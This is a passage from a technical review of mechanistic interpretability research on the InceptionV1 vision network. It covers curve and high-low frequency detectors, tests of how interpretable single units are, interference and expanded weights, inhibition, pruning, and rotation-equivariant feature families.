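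Labelling errors could produce much of this second result. The neuron is silent at about 890 of every 1,000 image positions. If the labeller wrongly saw a curve at 1% of these, the neuron would appear to miss about nine curves. Where the neuron does fire, its activations follow an exponential distribution, so they exceed three times their average at only five or six of the 1,000 positions. The false misses would therefore outnumber these clear detections.

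The researchers preferred to weight each image by how strongly it excites the neuron:

share of a category = (sum of activations in the category) / (sum of all activations)

Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output, an estimate the researchers considered conservative. That is still modest for one of the best-understood neurons in the network. If the strength of its firings follows an exponential distribution, the weakest 78% of firings produce about 45% of the output, so the neuron could reach 55% even if no curve was visible in any of those firings.

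The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Looking at hundreds of curves gave the labeller afterimages, which made faint curves hard to judge, and pictures of what excited the neuron often revealed subtle curves that the labeller had missed. The researchers even suggest that 3b:379 is better than people at finding curves. This evidence is partly circular, because the neuron gets much of its input from simpler curve and line detectors, so a picture of what excited it will tend to contain curves even if the photograph does not.

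**Drawn curves.** Synthetic images avoid the labelling problem because the experimenter knows what is in them. The researchers drew curves of varying radius and orientation and recorded the neurons' response to each. Some simple drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii but only a narrow range of orientations, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

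Curve-detecting neurons also responded partially to straight edges within a narrow range of angles, which makes sense if an edge is a curve with an infinite radius. To test whether the neurons responded to any shape with the right orientation, the researchers drew angles and gradually rounded them into curves. An angle excited a neuron when one of the angle's arms lined up with the neuron's preferred curve, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. The weak responses to edges and corners therefore look like partial matches to a curve rather than evidence that the neurons also detect a second feature.

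In the same drawings, barely visible changes in radius or orientation sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations, so a neuron with one clear function can still perform it unreliably.

In the last test, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one detector and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each neuron's tuning curve, a plot of its response against angle, had a bell-shaped bump around the neuron's preferred orientation. As one detector stopped firing, the next began. This is strong evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, because rotation leaves everything else in the photograph unchanged. There were some gaps in the coverage, partly filled by neurons that respond to two different orientations.

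Curve detectors are less pure in conv2d2 and mixed3a than in the later layer mixed3b, so being closer to the pixels does not always make a neuron purer. The earlier detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, an effect the researchers call an echo, while those in mixed3b do not.

Olah and colleagues add three kinds of evidence from the network's weights: how the network builds the detectors, how later layers use them, and whether people can rebuild them by hand. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues rebuilt them in *Curve Circuits* (2021), and their versions responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues still do not rule out other stimuli that excite the neurons rarely or weakly. This possibility matters because the toy models of superposition produced neurons with one strong feature and several weak ones.

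### High-low frequency detectors

The fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a are a better test than curve detectors of whether people can understand features they did not expect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports that the Circuits researchers would not have predicted them and came across them only while going through the early layers systematically. Researchers may have found curve detectors because they were looking for them, since neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals and anyone designing a vision system might include one.

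Frequency here means how quickly brightness changes across the image, so fine hair has a high frequency and a blurred wall has a low one. Each detector responds to high frequency on one side of its receptive field and low frequency on the other. One likely use is finding the edge of an in-focus object against a blurred background. The photographs that activated one detector most strongly included the mesh of a microphone and the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head.

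In other photographs, the same detector fired at the text of a watermark and where an MP3 player's brushed metal met its shiny screen. The neurons are therefore not simply boundary detectors, since fine texture can give way to smooth within a single object. But the next layer, mixed3b, does use them as evidence of boundaries. Of the 20 mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries of some kind.

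The researchers adapted their drawn stimuli to this family by putting a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They varied the orientation of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen neurons covered the full circle. Feature visualisations made with the diversity term kept the same contrast between fine and coarse patterns.

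These results are convincing evidence of the detectors' main function, but the evidence that they detect nothing else is weaker than for curve detectors. The article shows the photographs that excited a neuron most, but has no equivalent of the hand-labelled sample across all activation levels. The high-frequency side of the visualisations was also mostly green and magenta, perhaps because some of the inputs respond slightly to those colours. The detectors may therefore be more sensitive to colour than their name implies.

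The family was also less surprising to neuroscientists. In 2019, following work on blur-selective cells in macaque cortex, neuroscientists had looked for blur selectivity in AlexNet, an older image classifier, and found units that responded to boundaries where the amount of blur changed. This makes the detectors more credible, since a separate group found something very similar with different methods.

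### Doubts about the labels

The families are human categories. The Circuits researchers suspected that some were real divisions in the network, but they described others as categories of convenience or said they had little confidence in them. A single neuron can also fit more than one family. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* lists neuron 376 in mixed3b among the object boundary detectors, while Gorton describes it as responding to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side. Both descriptions fit, so a researcher could file it under either boundaries or fur.

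*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) presents a method for finding such structure without sorting neurons by hand. The method collects a layer's activations, uses dimensionality reduction to find the directions along which they vary most, and generates images at points along each direction. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, it recovered the dimensions its authors had expected. This suggests that people did not simply impose the main dimensions of variation in those layers. The result does not validate the more complicated families in mixed3b, where classification is hardest.

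Automatic labels can be worse than human ones. One method matches each neuron to the concept in a labelled image set that correlates best with its activations. In mixed3b, it matched several apparent curve and boundary detectors to objects that such an early layer could hardly recognise. It matched neuron 372 most closely to cats, although the neuron seems to detect whiskers pointing left. The method could choose only from the concepts in the image set, which did not include the right one.

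The approach does, however, provide a way to test whether people or programs could find a plausible meaning for any direction. If they could, rotating a layer's axes should not affect how well single units match concepts. Researchers who applied the approach to several vision networks found that rotation could destroy this match without making the layer any worse at distinguishing images. At least by this measure, the original neurons correspond to concepts better than arbitrary directions do.

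Looking only at top examples can also mislead, as the clocks showed. Gorton therefore divides the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into ten equal intervals and samples images from each. This ensures that the sample includes moderate activations even though they are uncommon. It does not show how often each level occurs, so all ten rows of images could look convincing even if most of a neuron's activations fall in the lowest and least clear interval.

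Conversely, a neuron with weak or strange responses can look polysemantic only because it has been mislabeled. Neuron 406 in mixed4a, the layer just after early vision, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. Its responses to photographs suggest that it simply detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

### Tests with other judges

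The taxonomy relied on experts who had spent years with the network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether other people could understand single units. Crowd workers saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least, then decided which of two new images would excite it more. The experiment covered 767 units in nine networks, including InceptionV1, which the paper calls GoogLeNet, and about 30 people judged each unit.

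With photographs as examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Feature visualisations helped them less than photographs did in every network. This suggests that reading feature visualisations takes practice, but it doesn't undermine the causal argument for them.

For most of the networks, a unit's score had little to do with how deep its layer was. This is weak evidence against the view that early neurons are especially clean, because the experiment could barely test it. The 84 GoogLeNet units came only from the nine Inception blocks, and just two of those, mixed3a and mixed3b, are among the first five layers. That would give about 19 early-vision units on average, and none from the first three layers.

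The task does not require a unit to have a single meaning. If nine examples include both cat faces and car fronts, a participant can correctly choose a new picture of either. A polysemantic neuron could therefore score higher than a neuron that detects only one subtle texture.

The original task also used the images with the most extreme activations. When the researchers drew the new images from the 99th percentile of activations instead, people's performance fell sharply, and with feature visualisations it fell almost to chance. This shows that recognising the images that activate a unit most strongly is a poor guide to understanding how it ordinarily behaves. The researchers ran this harder version only on two variants of ResNet-50, a later network, so people might not fail in the same way on early vision. Units that fired sparsely were no easier to interpret than others.

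Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would have cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar images look. For a new image q, it calculates

Δ(q) = (average similarity to the exciting examples) − (average similarity to the unexciting ones)

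If q⁺ is the new image that really excites the unit and q⁻ the one that does not, the estimated chance of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

These scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allowed. The program also selected the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in GoogLeNet, with average scores of 0.99 and 0.63, and participants then found the first group much easier, as predicted. Across 835 networks, a layer's position and width affected its units' scores, so the weak effect of depth in the smaller study may not hold more generally.

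A unit with several meanings can still do well on the automated score, as it can on the human task. The automated score also has a drawback for early vision, because it treats a channel's average activation over the whole image as the unit's response. A photograph with one perfect curve may therefore rank below one with faint curves everywhere, even though the first better shows what a curve detector does at a single position.

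*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) separately measures two properties that these scores combine. It converts the images that excite a neuron into vectors representing their content, then measures how clear their common theme is ("clarity") and whether they contain several distinct themes ("polysemanticity"). The researchers also compared the measures with human judgement in user studies. These measures are closer to what one would want to know about early vision, but they depend on what the vectors represent. A measure that groups photographs by their objects could score a curve detector as polysemantic, because the same curve appears on clocks, cups and wheels.

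## Reading algorithms from the weights

A weight is easy to interpret once you know what it connects. In the first layer of a vision network, each weight links a neuron to the red, green or blue value of one pixel, so a neuron's weights can be displayed as a small picture. In later layers, each weight links two neurons and is hard to interpret until someone works out what both detect. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. There they could usually read a weight as a relation between two known features, such as a small curve in a particular position being evidence for a larger one.

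Polysemantic neurons make it impossible to read an algorithm directly from the weights. Suppose a neuron that responds to both fur and wheels feeds a neuron that responds to both dogs and buses. Fur is evidence for dogs and wheels are evidence for buses, so a positive weight is useful. But the same weight also makes fur count as evidence for buses and wheels as evidence for dogs, and other neurons have to cancel these effects. A reader can't tell from the weight alone which two connections are useful and which two are accidental. If each neuron had five meanings, there would be 25 connections to sort.

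### Interference weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that clean features are not enough to read an algorithm from the weights. A sparse autoencoder might replace the mixed neurons with such features, and researchers could then calculate the weight between each pair of features. But if two layers hold their features in superposition, the weights between those features are in superposition too, and many of them are by-products of packing the features into shared neurons.

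The three arrows at twelve, four and eight o'clock show how this happens. Suppose the next layer only needs to copy each feature. The ideal weights are 1 from each feature to its own copy and 0 to the other two, but the actual weights are the dot products of the arrows, so the 0s become −½. These six weights of −½ are interference weights, which make each feature inhibit the copies of the other two even though copying requires no inhibition.

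Olah, Turner and Conerly consider two definitions of interference. Under the first, it is the difference between the observed weights and those a larger network would learn if it had room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. The weights of −½ meet both definitions, since their only effect after the ReLU is to distort the readings when features are active together.

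Ignoring small weights does not remove all the interference, because interference weights can be as large as real ones. In a toy network that packed 128 features into 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size. Large interference weights also occur in trained models. In the model studied in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the largest direct weight from the word fragment "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next fragment, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

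If the early layers of vision models have little superposition, their weights should contain little interference, and most of the largest weights should reflect real connections between features. Curve detectors are the best-studied test of this.

### The curve circuit

Gabor filters in the first layers combine into detectors for short lines, these combine into detectors for longer lines and small curves, and those combine into the ten full curve detectors in mixed3b. The last step, from the early curve detectors in mixed3a, is the easiest to follow.

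Before its ReLU, a neuron's value at image position p is

z(p) = b + Σ_c Σ_δ w_c(δ) a_c(p + δ)

where a_c is the activation of channel c in the layer below, b is the bias, and δ runs over the 25 positions of a 5×5 window. Mixed3a has 256 channels, so each curve detector has 6,400 weights. For any one input channel there are only 25, which fit in a small grid that a person can look at.

When the input channel is an early curve detector with the same orientation as the full detector, the weights in the grid trace the curve. Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights along an arc, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. At each point on the arc, a small curve with the right orientation adds to the total.

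In a simplified version of this algorithm, the weight is 1 at five positions that trace an arch and 0 at the other twenty. If the image contains that arch, the early detector fires at all five positions and the total is 5. A fragment covering two positions gives 2. A straight edge touching the top of the arch gives a small positive total, because it weakly activates the early detector where the edge and the arch run together. The algorithm should therefore produce the weak responses to edges and corners that *Curve Detectors* reports.

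Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. In the simplified version, an arch that curves the wrong way gives −5, which the ReLU turns into zero.

The real weights contain finer detail. An arch climbs at its left end and falls at its right end, so a slightly tilted early detector matches one end better than the other. Olah and colleagues often found larger weights at the end that matches better. The weights also rotate with each curve detector's preferred orientation, so after understanding one of the ten detectors, a person needs little further explanation of the others.

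### Multiplying out the bottleneck

InceptionV1 does not store these 5×5 grids, because a 32-channel bottleneck comes before the 5×5 filters in mixed3b. If U_kc is the weight from channel c to bottleneck channel k, and V_k(δ) is the weight from k to the curve detector, the researchers calculate

w_c(δ) = Σ_k V_k(δ) U_kc

and study the result. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, call these expanded weights. They recommend skipping over bottlenecks in this way because the channels inside are often polysemantic, whereas the wider layers on either side are easier to read.

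The 614,400 expanded weights of the branch's 96 neurons are not independent, because they are all calculated from 84,992 stored numbers. At each position in the window, a neuron's 256 weights have to be a mixture of the same 32 patterns. A useful weight from one channel may therefore come with an unwanted weight from another, so interference weights can appear even if every neuron before and after the bottleneck is clean.

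This calculation ignores the ReLU, which can also matter. Suppose a bottleneck channel computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is the matching early curve and x₂ the opposite one, and feeds the curve detector with a weight of 1. The opposite curve can then only cancel excitation from x₁. If it appears alone, the channel outputs zero and the detector receives no inhibition, even though the expanded weights of +1 and −1 look like ordinary excitation and inhibition.

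The simple reading still holds for the curve detectors despite this objection. Opposite curves produce the detectors' most negative values before the ReLU, so at least some of the inhibition passes through the bottleneck.

### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

People are good at seeing patterns in pictures, so the researchers wanted a check that did not depend on their reading of each grid of weights. They wrote a Python program that filled in the weights of a new network, with hundreds of neurons over five layers, from their description of the algorithm, without copying any values from InceptionV1. The program started from Gabor filters. At each stage, it placed positive weights along the tangents of the shape it was building and repeated the pattern at many orientations. The network had around 50,000 parameters, but the program could be short because most of them were rotated copies.

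*Curve Circuits* reports that hand-written detectors approximately match the natural ones, based on how both respond to drawn curves. This test is demanding in one respect, because errors in an early layer would have spread through the later ones.

The hand-written detectors were not robust to changes in colour and texture, which the natural ones mostly ignore. The shape neurons in InceptionV1 also take in texture and other surface cues layer by layer, but the rebuilt circuit reproduces only the geometry. Drawn curves are therefore a lenient comparison, since they contain little variation in colour or texture.

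The rebuild shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 does nothing else. It is also not purely a test of reading weights, because an engineer who had never examined the network might have thought of building curves out of short edges. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm is the arrangement of its weights.

Editing the original network tests a reading of its weights more directly. Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. In Olah's example from later layers, removing a detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right.

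### Alternatives, absences and boundaries

Curve detectors mostly add up matching pieces. Other circuits in early vision carry out something closer to logic.

Complex Gabor neurons ignore which side of an edge is dark by adding the responses of a Gabor filter and its negative. Their 1×1 filters cannot combine inputs from neighbouring positions, so to ignore the edge's exact position as well, they need positive weights from several such pairs whose stripes are offset from one another.

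When a pattern of stripes shifts by an angle φ (360 degrees is one full cycle), the output of one pair varies as |cos φ|, which falls to zero at some shifts. A second pair, offset by a quarter of a cycle, contributes |sin φ|. The total, |cos φ| + |sin φ|, stays between 1 and about 1.41, so the neuron responds almost equally at every shift.

Olah and colleagues use the term "union over cases" for this pattern, in which the network detects each case separately and then adds the results. They found a more elaborate version in later layers, where separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Over three layers the two pathways inhibit each other, and then both feed neurons that respond to either direction. The researchers were somewhat surprised that training had produced this, because a neuron could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

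**Black-and-white detectors.** Nearly all the large weights into these mixed3a neurons are negative and come from colour detectors. Roughly, such a neuron computes NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...), or in numbers

ReLU(b − c₁ − c₂ − ...)

where each c is the strength of one colour. Some other input or a positive bias, written here as b, has to make the neuron fire by default. If b is 1, any one colour at strength 1 is enough to silence it.

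In the next layer, neuron 208 of mixed3b combines several of these detectors. The direct weights show which detectors it uses, but the expanded weights from conv2d2, two layers back, show more clearly that it responds when the centre of its window has no colour. The expanded weights exaggerate the effect of strong colours, because once one colour has reduced a detector's activation to zero, a second colour cannot reduce it further.

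One cue that boundary detectors use is the change from fine to coarse texture that high-low frequency detectors respond to. The network could plausibly have built high-low frequency detectors in at least two ways. It could have joined smaller pieces that already had a direction, as it does for curves, or arranged pieces with no direction in a particular layout.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the weights support the second. The strongest inputs from conv2d2 fall into two groups, one responding to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, and every detector in the family uses the same two groups. Fine texture excites a detector on one side of its receptive field and inhibits it on the other, and coarse texture does the reverse. The researchers checked the grouping by factorising the weights and testing the two factors on drawn patterns. Each factor responded to the expected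 frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation.

The weights from neuron 181 in conv2d2 to one of the detectors follow the layout for fine texture, which is not what the researchers would have guessed. The neuron already responds to a contrast between two textures, so it could have signalled the boundary directly, and its weights should then have formed a positive stripe down the middle. A reader who relied only on the neuron's label would have got its role wrong.

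Neuron 345 in mixed3b then combines the cues to detect vertical boundaries. It has positive weights along a vertical line from high-low frequency detectors, edge detectors, colour-contrast detectors and line-ending detectors. It responds whether the fine texture is on the left or the right, so this is another union over cases.

Expanded weights fail badly on neuron 345 because they leave out the ReLUs between layers. Let L and R be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right sides. One group of high-low frequency detectors computes something like ReLU(L − R) and the other ReLU(R − L). Their sum grows with the difference between the sides, but without the ReLUs it becomes (L − R) + (R − L), which is zero. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation for a texture neuron in conv2d2, which strongly affects the detectors that feed neuron 345 but has expanded weights to neuron 345 that nearly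 vanish. Expanding the weights from the pixels to a complex Gabor would produce the same cancellation. It can happen whenever a neuron combines opposite cases, so a missing connection in expanded weights is poor evidence that two neurons are unrelated.

Researchers can avoid the problem by reading the weights one layer at a time, or by measuring how a small change in one neuron affects another on a particular image. The second method keeps the ReLUs in their actual state, but it explains the network's behaviour only on that image.

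### What inhibition is for

The network learns weights that give opposite curves very negative values, even though the ReLU discards everything below zero. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, argue that negative weights matter when an image also excites the neuron. They searched for "maximally tense images", which strongly excite and inhibit a neuron at the same time. Without the negative weights, the neuron would incorrectly fire for these images.

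The method multiplies each activation in the layer below by the effect that a small change in it would have on the neuron. The positive products add up to the total excitation E⁺ and the negative ones to the total inhibition E⁻, and the difference between them closely matches the neuron's value before the ReLU. That value may be close to zero both for a blank patch of colour, where E⁺ and E⁻ are low, and for a tense image, where both are high.

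Hamblin and colleagues applied this to the curve detector 3b:379. In some tense images, a curve with the right orientation appeared in one part of the window and an inhibiting curve appeared in another, which fits the circuit Olah and colleagues described. In others, excitation and inhibition came from different channels at the same position, and the researchers found these images harder to interpret. So even for this neuron, the account of matching and opposite curves does not readily explain every case of inhibition.

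Superposition is another reason for inhibition, because negative weights can cancel the interference between overlapping features. Hamblin and colleagues trained toy networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers, which takes 12 hidden neurons to do exactly. With 12 neurons, each input affected only its own output, but with 10, 8 or 6, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. A tense image might therefore reveal part of an algorithm, or it might only show the network cancelling interference.

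However, inhibition alone does not imply superposition. A network that computes "A or B but not both" needs negative weights even when it has enough neurons to represent each feature separately, because it must switch the output off when both A and B are present.

To look for a difference between layers, Hamblin and colleagues picked 20 random neurons per layer of InceptionV1 and found the images that produced the most excitation and inhibition in each. If interference is common, the same images should disturb many neurons at once. They measured the overlap as

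U = (number of different images selected) / (total number of selections)

which is 1 if every neuron selects different images and 1/20 if all 20 select the same ones. In the deeper layers U was much lower than in the early ones. When they selected images by how strongly the neurons fired, U stayed near 1 throughout the network.

We would expect this if early vision contains less superposition, and the evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's labels for the neurons. But it is indirect, because a photograph crowded with detail might activate many channels in the deeper layers, and so produce a lot of excitation and inhibition in every neuron there, without any features sharing directions.

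### The weights nobody has explained

The accounts above rest on the largest weights. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of the curve detectors' many smaller weights. *Visualizing Weights* also leaves open how much these weights matter, and suggests that polysemantic neurons could be obscuring something important in them.

Small weights can add up. Suppose 100 of a curve detector's 6,400 weights have size 1 and the other 6,300 have size 0.05. The sizes of the small weights total 315, while those of the large ones total 100. If the small weights had random signs and all the inputs were equally active, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical sum of about 4. If they were organised, they could have more effect than all the weights the researchers had interpreted. The hand-written detectors lack robustness, which suggests that at least some of the unexplained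 weights do useful work, perhaps by correcting for colour and texture.

Results from pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, are less reassuring than they first appear. Researchers have removed about 90% of the parameters of some vision models without reducing accuracy, mostly by deleting the smallest weights. But they retrained the networks afterwards, so the remaining weights may have changed to compensate for the deleted ones.

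Pruning can also find circuits automatically. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) builds on the hand analysis of InceptionV1 by extracting the part of a network that a chosen feature depends on. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* looks for the circuits behind whole object categories, and finds that some pairs of circuits share less than 1% of their parts and others more than 99%. It suggests that the full network may use inhibition to manage competition between these pathways. Such methods can cover far more neurons than people can by hand, but someone still has to interpret the extracted circuits.

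A stricter test removes weights one at a time, without retraining, and measures the change in loss. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* did this in 2026 for a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, which became about 331 million weights when written out between interpretable units. It also scored each weight by how much it changed the model's output. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, in a model whose final training loss was about 3.3. Choosing the weights by size instead raised the loss much more.

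A weight's size was a poor predictor of whether it helped, because helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. In a random sample, nearly half of all weights helped on average, most of them very slightly. If the same were true of InceptionV1, reading the largest weights would give an incomplete and sometimes misleading account of what it computes. This approach should work better in early vision, because the neurons are cleaner and the curve circuit makes geometric sense, unlike "IN" followed by "utions". Repeating the measurement on each curve detector's 6,400 weights would show how much better it works.

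Another approach is to train networks with few weights, so that there is no long tail to explain. Gao and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are zero and extracted small circuits for individual tasks, with some loss of capability. When Drori repeated the approach, the circuits were again small and interpretable, but some were unfaithful to what the model computed. A circuit can therefore be easy to read and still be the wrong explanation, so the curve circuit needs evidence from edits and ablations as well as from its weights.

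## Feature families and the organisation of whole layers

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b have roughly the same weights, rotated to different angles. If most of early vision were like this, its 1,056 neurons would be described by a much shorter list of patterns. Researchers have looked for larger-scale order in families of similar features and in the way those families gather in one part of a layer.

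### Copies of one feature

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe the families as a form of equivariance. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as applying a matching transformation g to its output:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Convolution guarantees that when a photograph shifts to the right, the activations shift with it. InceptionV1 partly learned to treat rotations the same way, though nobody designed it to.

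If the ten curve detectors were evenly spaced in orientation, they would be 36 degrees apart. Rotating the image by 36 degrees around one position would then shift each detector's activation there to the next detector, and the last detector's to the first. The real detectors are unevenly spaced, so this holds only approximately.

Rotation is only one of the ways in which members of a family differ.

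| What varies | Example | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Curves, lines, hatched textures | Curves repeat after 360°, lines after 180°, hatching after 90° |
| Scale | Circles | Larger versions usually appear in later layers |
| Hue | A spot of one colour surrounded by its opposite | Present up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Hue and orientation | One colour next to its opposite | Swapping the colours is the same as a half turn |
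| Left and right | Dog snouts, S-curves | Common in the middle layers, where rotated copies are rarer |

Olah and colleagues write that the vast majority of early vision features seem to vary in orientation, hue, scale or some combination of these. They also apply the idea of a family more loosely, for example to dog-head detectors that differ in snout length. These looser families are harder to test because no simple operation lengthens a snout, whereas one can rotate a photograph of a curve and check whether the next detector fires.

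### Weights that rotate

The weights between two families have the same symmetry. Take four early curve detectors in mixed3a, 90 degrees apart, and the four full curve detectors in mixed3b with the same orientations. Each of the 16 pairs has its own small grid of weights. If w_ij(δ) is the weight from early detector j to full detector i at position δ in the grid, and R is a quarter turn, then equivariance requires

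w_{i+1, j+1}(Rδ) = w_ij(δ)

If both detectors turn by 90 degrees, the grid of weights between them turns by 90 degrees and is otherwise unchanged. The pattern of weights depends only on the angle between the two detectors, so the 16 grids contain four patterns. Two of these are the positive and negative arcs of the curve circuit, for angles of zero and 180 degrees. For ten evenly spaced detectors in each layer, the same rule would reduce 100 grids to ten patterns.

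Engineers who build rotational symmetry into a network constrain its weights to follow this rule. InceptionV1's weights follow it approximately without this constraint. It is hard to tell from this example how closely they do, because the researchers chose these four detectors for their clean weights and even spacing.

Other circuits create or remove orientation. High-low frequency detectors, for example, get their orientation only from the layout of their weights. Conversely, colour-contrast detectors arranged around a point form a detector for a green spot on purple, which looks the same at every angle. A ring of line detectors detects a small circle if each line is perpendicular to the radius, and diverging lines if each line runs along the radius. A change of colour across the line also excites line detectors, and a change along it inhibits them, whatever the two colours are.

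This symmetry gives an independent clue about superposition. Interference weights depend on which features happen to share neurons, so there is no reason to expect them to match after a rotation. If one curve detector also represented cats and the next also represented wheels, their weights should differ in ways that rotation could not explain. Weights that match after a rotation therefore suggest little interference, at least among the neurons that researchers picked as examples.

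To check that they were not fooling themselves, Olah and colleagues trained a new network on ImageNet in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond the same way regardless of rotation. Its accuracy was very low because nobody had tuned it, but its version of mixed3b contained counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, boundaries, oriented fur and divots (sharp curves that stick out). The researchers count this as a successful prediction. Since the design required the rotated copies, the evidence is that the network used them for the same patterns as InceptionV1, though the researchers judged the resemblance by eye.

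### Measuring equivariance automatically

Families found by hand raise an obvious worry, which is that people notice the neurons that match and overlook the ones that don't. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, replaced the human with a search. For each channel c and rotation g, they calculated

E(c, g) = max over c′ of corr( f_c(g·x), g·f_c′(x) )

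They showed the network a rotated image and recorded channel c's activation map. They then rotated each channel's map for the upright image by the same angle and looked for the channel c′ whose rotated map correlated best with c's map for the rotated image. For a curve detector, c′ should be another member of its family. Using c itself instead of c′ gives an invariance score, which is high for a channel whose response doesn't depend on orientation.

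The equivariance score was higher than the invariance score in the early parts of six ImageNet models, including InceptionV1's successor Inception-v3, and the difference was larger than in the late parts. So early layers appear to contain many rotated copies of the same features in different channels. In a separate test, the early layers of a seven-layer network learned about as much rotation equivariance from upright handwritten digits as from randomly rotated ones.

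This is better evidence than a gallery of chosen neurons, but part of the gap between the two scores comes from how they are defined. The equivariance score takes the best match among all the channels in a layer, while the invariance score uses a single comparison, so chance resemblance raises the first more than the second. The method also works only for multiples of 90 degrees, because other rotations don't map a square grid onto itself.

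Equivariance scores can easily miss a feature family. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) reports an equivariance score of about 0.95 in the early layers of ResNet-18, falling with depth, while invariance rises from 0.11 to 0.34. The SEIS score measures whether the spatial layout of activations survives small distortions, with rotations of at most 15 degrees. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) found that the score counts information that has moved between channels as lost. Information moves between channels when one curve detector stops firing and the next one starts, so the score of 0.95 must reflect something other than families and doesn't support the idea that they are an early-layer phenomenon.

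Schlesinger and colleagues instead propose a measure that compares the similarities between a layer's responses to a set of images before and after the images are rotated. Reordering the neurons leaves these similarities unchanged, so a perfect family gets the maximum score. A layer whose responses did not change with rotation would also get the maximum score, so a high score alone cannot show that a layer contains families.

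### Why families form

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, January 2026) offers one explanation. It proves that if a network is equivariant to some transformation, meaning that its output either changes to match or stays the same, then every layer must be equivariant too, provided the network's function determines its weights up to harmless changes such as reordering neurons. In an ordinary network with a separate activation function on each neuron, a symmetry inside a layer usually takes the form of neurons changing places, perhaps with a change of scale or sign, as the neurons in a feature family do.

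They illustrate this with small networks that they trained on tiny photographs and pushed to treat mirror images alike. With the hyperbolic tangent as the activation function, most first-layer filters were symmetric or had a mirrored copy, sometimes with its sign reversed.

The theorem doesn't yet cover InceptionV1, because nobody has proved the condition on the weights for deep ReLU networks. A more basic problem is that ImageNet photographs are nearly all upright, so treating an upside-down dog like an upright one wouldn't help the network, yet its early layers contain curves at every angle. The theorem fits the mirrored pairs of the middle layers better, since a dog facing left is as common as one facing right. A simpler explanation seems more likely for early vision. A small patch of an upright photograph can contain an edge or a curve at almost any angle, and the network needs to detect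 them all. The digit experiment also suggests this, since rotating the digits made little difference to the early layers.

### Group crosscoders

All of these methods examine neurons or whole layers. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) builds the search for feature families into a sparse autoencoder, which lets it also find features that no single neuron represents.

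The method rotates each image to 16 angles, 22.5 degrees apart, and mirrors each rotation, giving 32 versions. The crosscoder takes only the 480 activations of mixed3b at one position in the original image and predicts the activations at the corresponding position in all 32 versions, a total of 15,360 numbers. Each direction dᵢ in its dictionary therefore has 32 blocks of 480 numbers, which describe how the layer responds to one pattern at each angle, both mirrored and unmirrored.

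Rotating the pattern amounts to shuffling the blocks. Two features are therefore rotated or mirrored copies if some shuffle g makes their directions match, which Gorton measures by

Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g(dⱼ))

where the cosine is 1 for identical directions. Grouping features by this similarity gave clusters that largely corresponded to the families people had found by hand. One cluster of divots and corners ran from angular shapes to rounded ones. An ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same layer gave much less distinct groups.

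Comparing the blocks within a single feature shows its rotational symmetry. The blocks of a curve feature matched again only after a full turn, while those of a line feature also matched after half a turn, as expected from their geometry. The method found this difference without labels identifying which features were lines.

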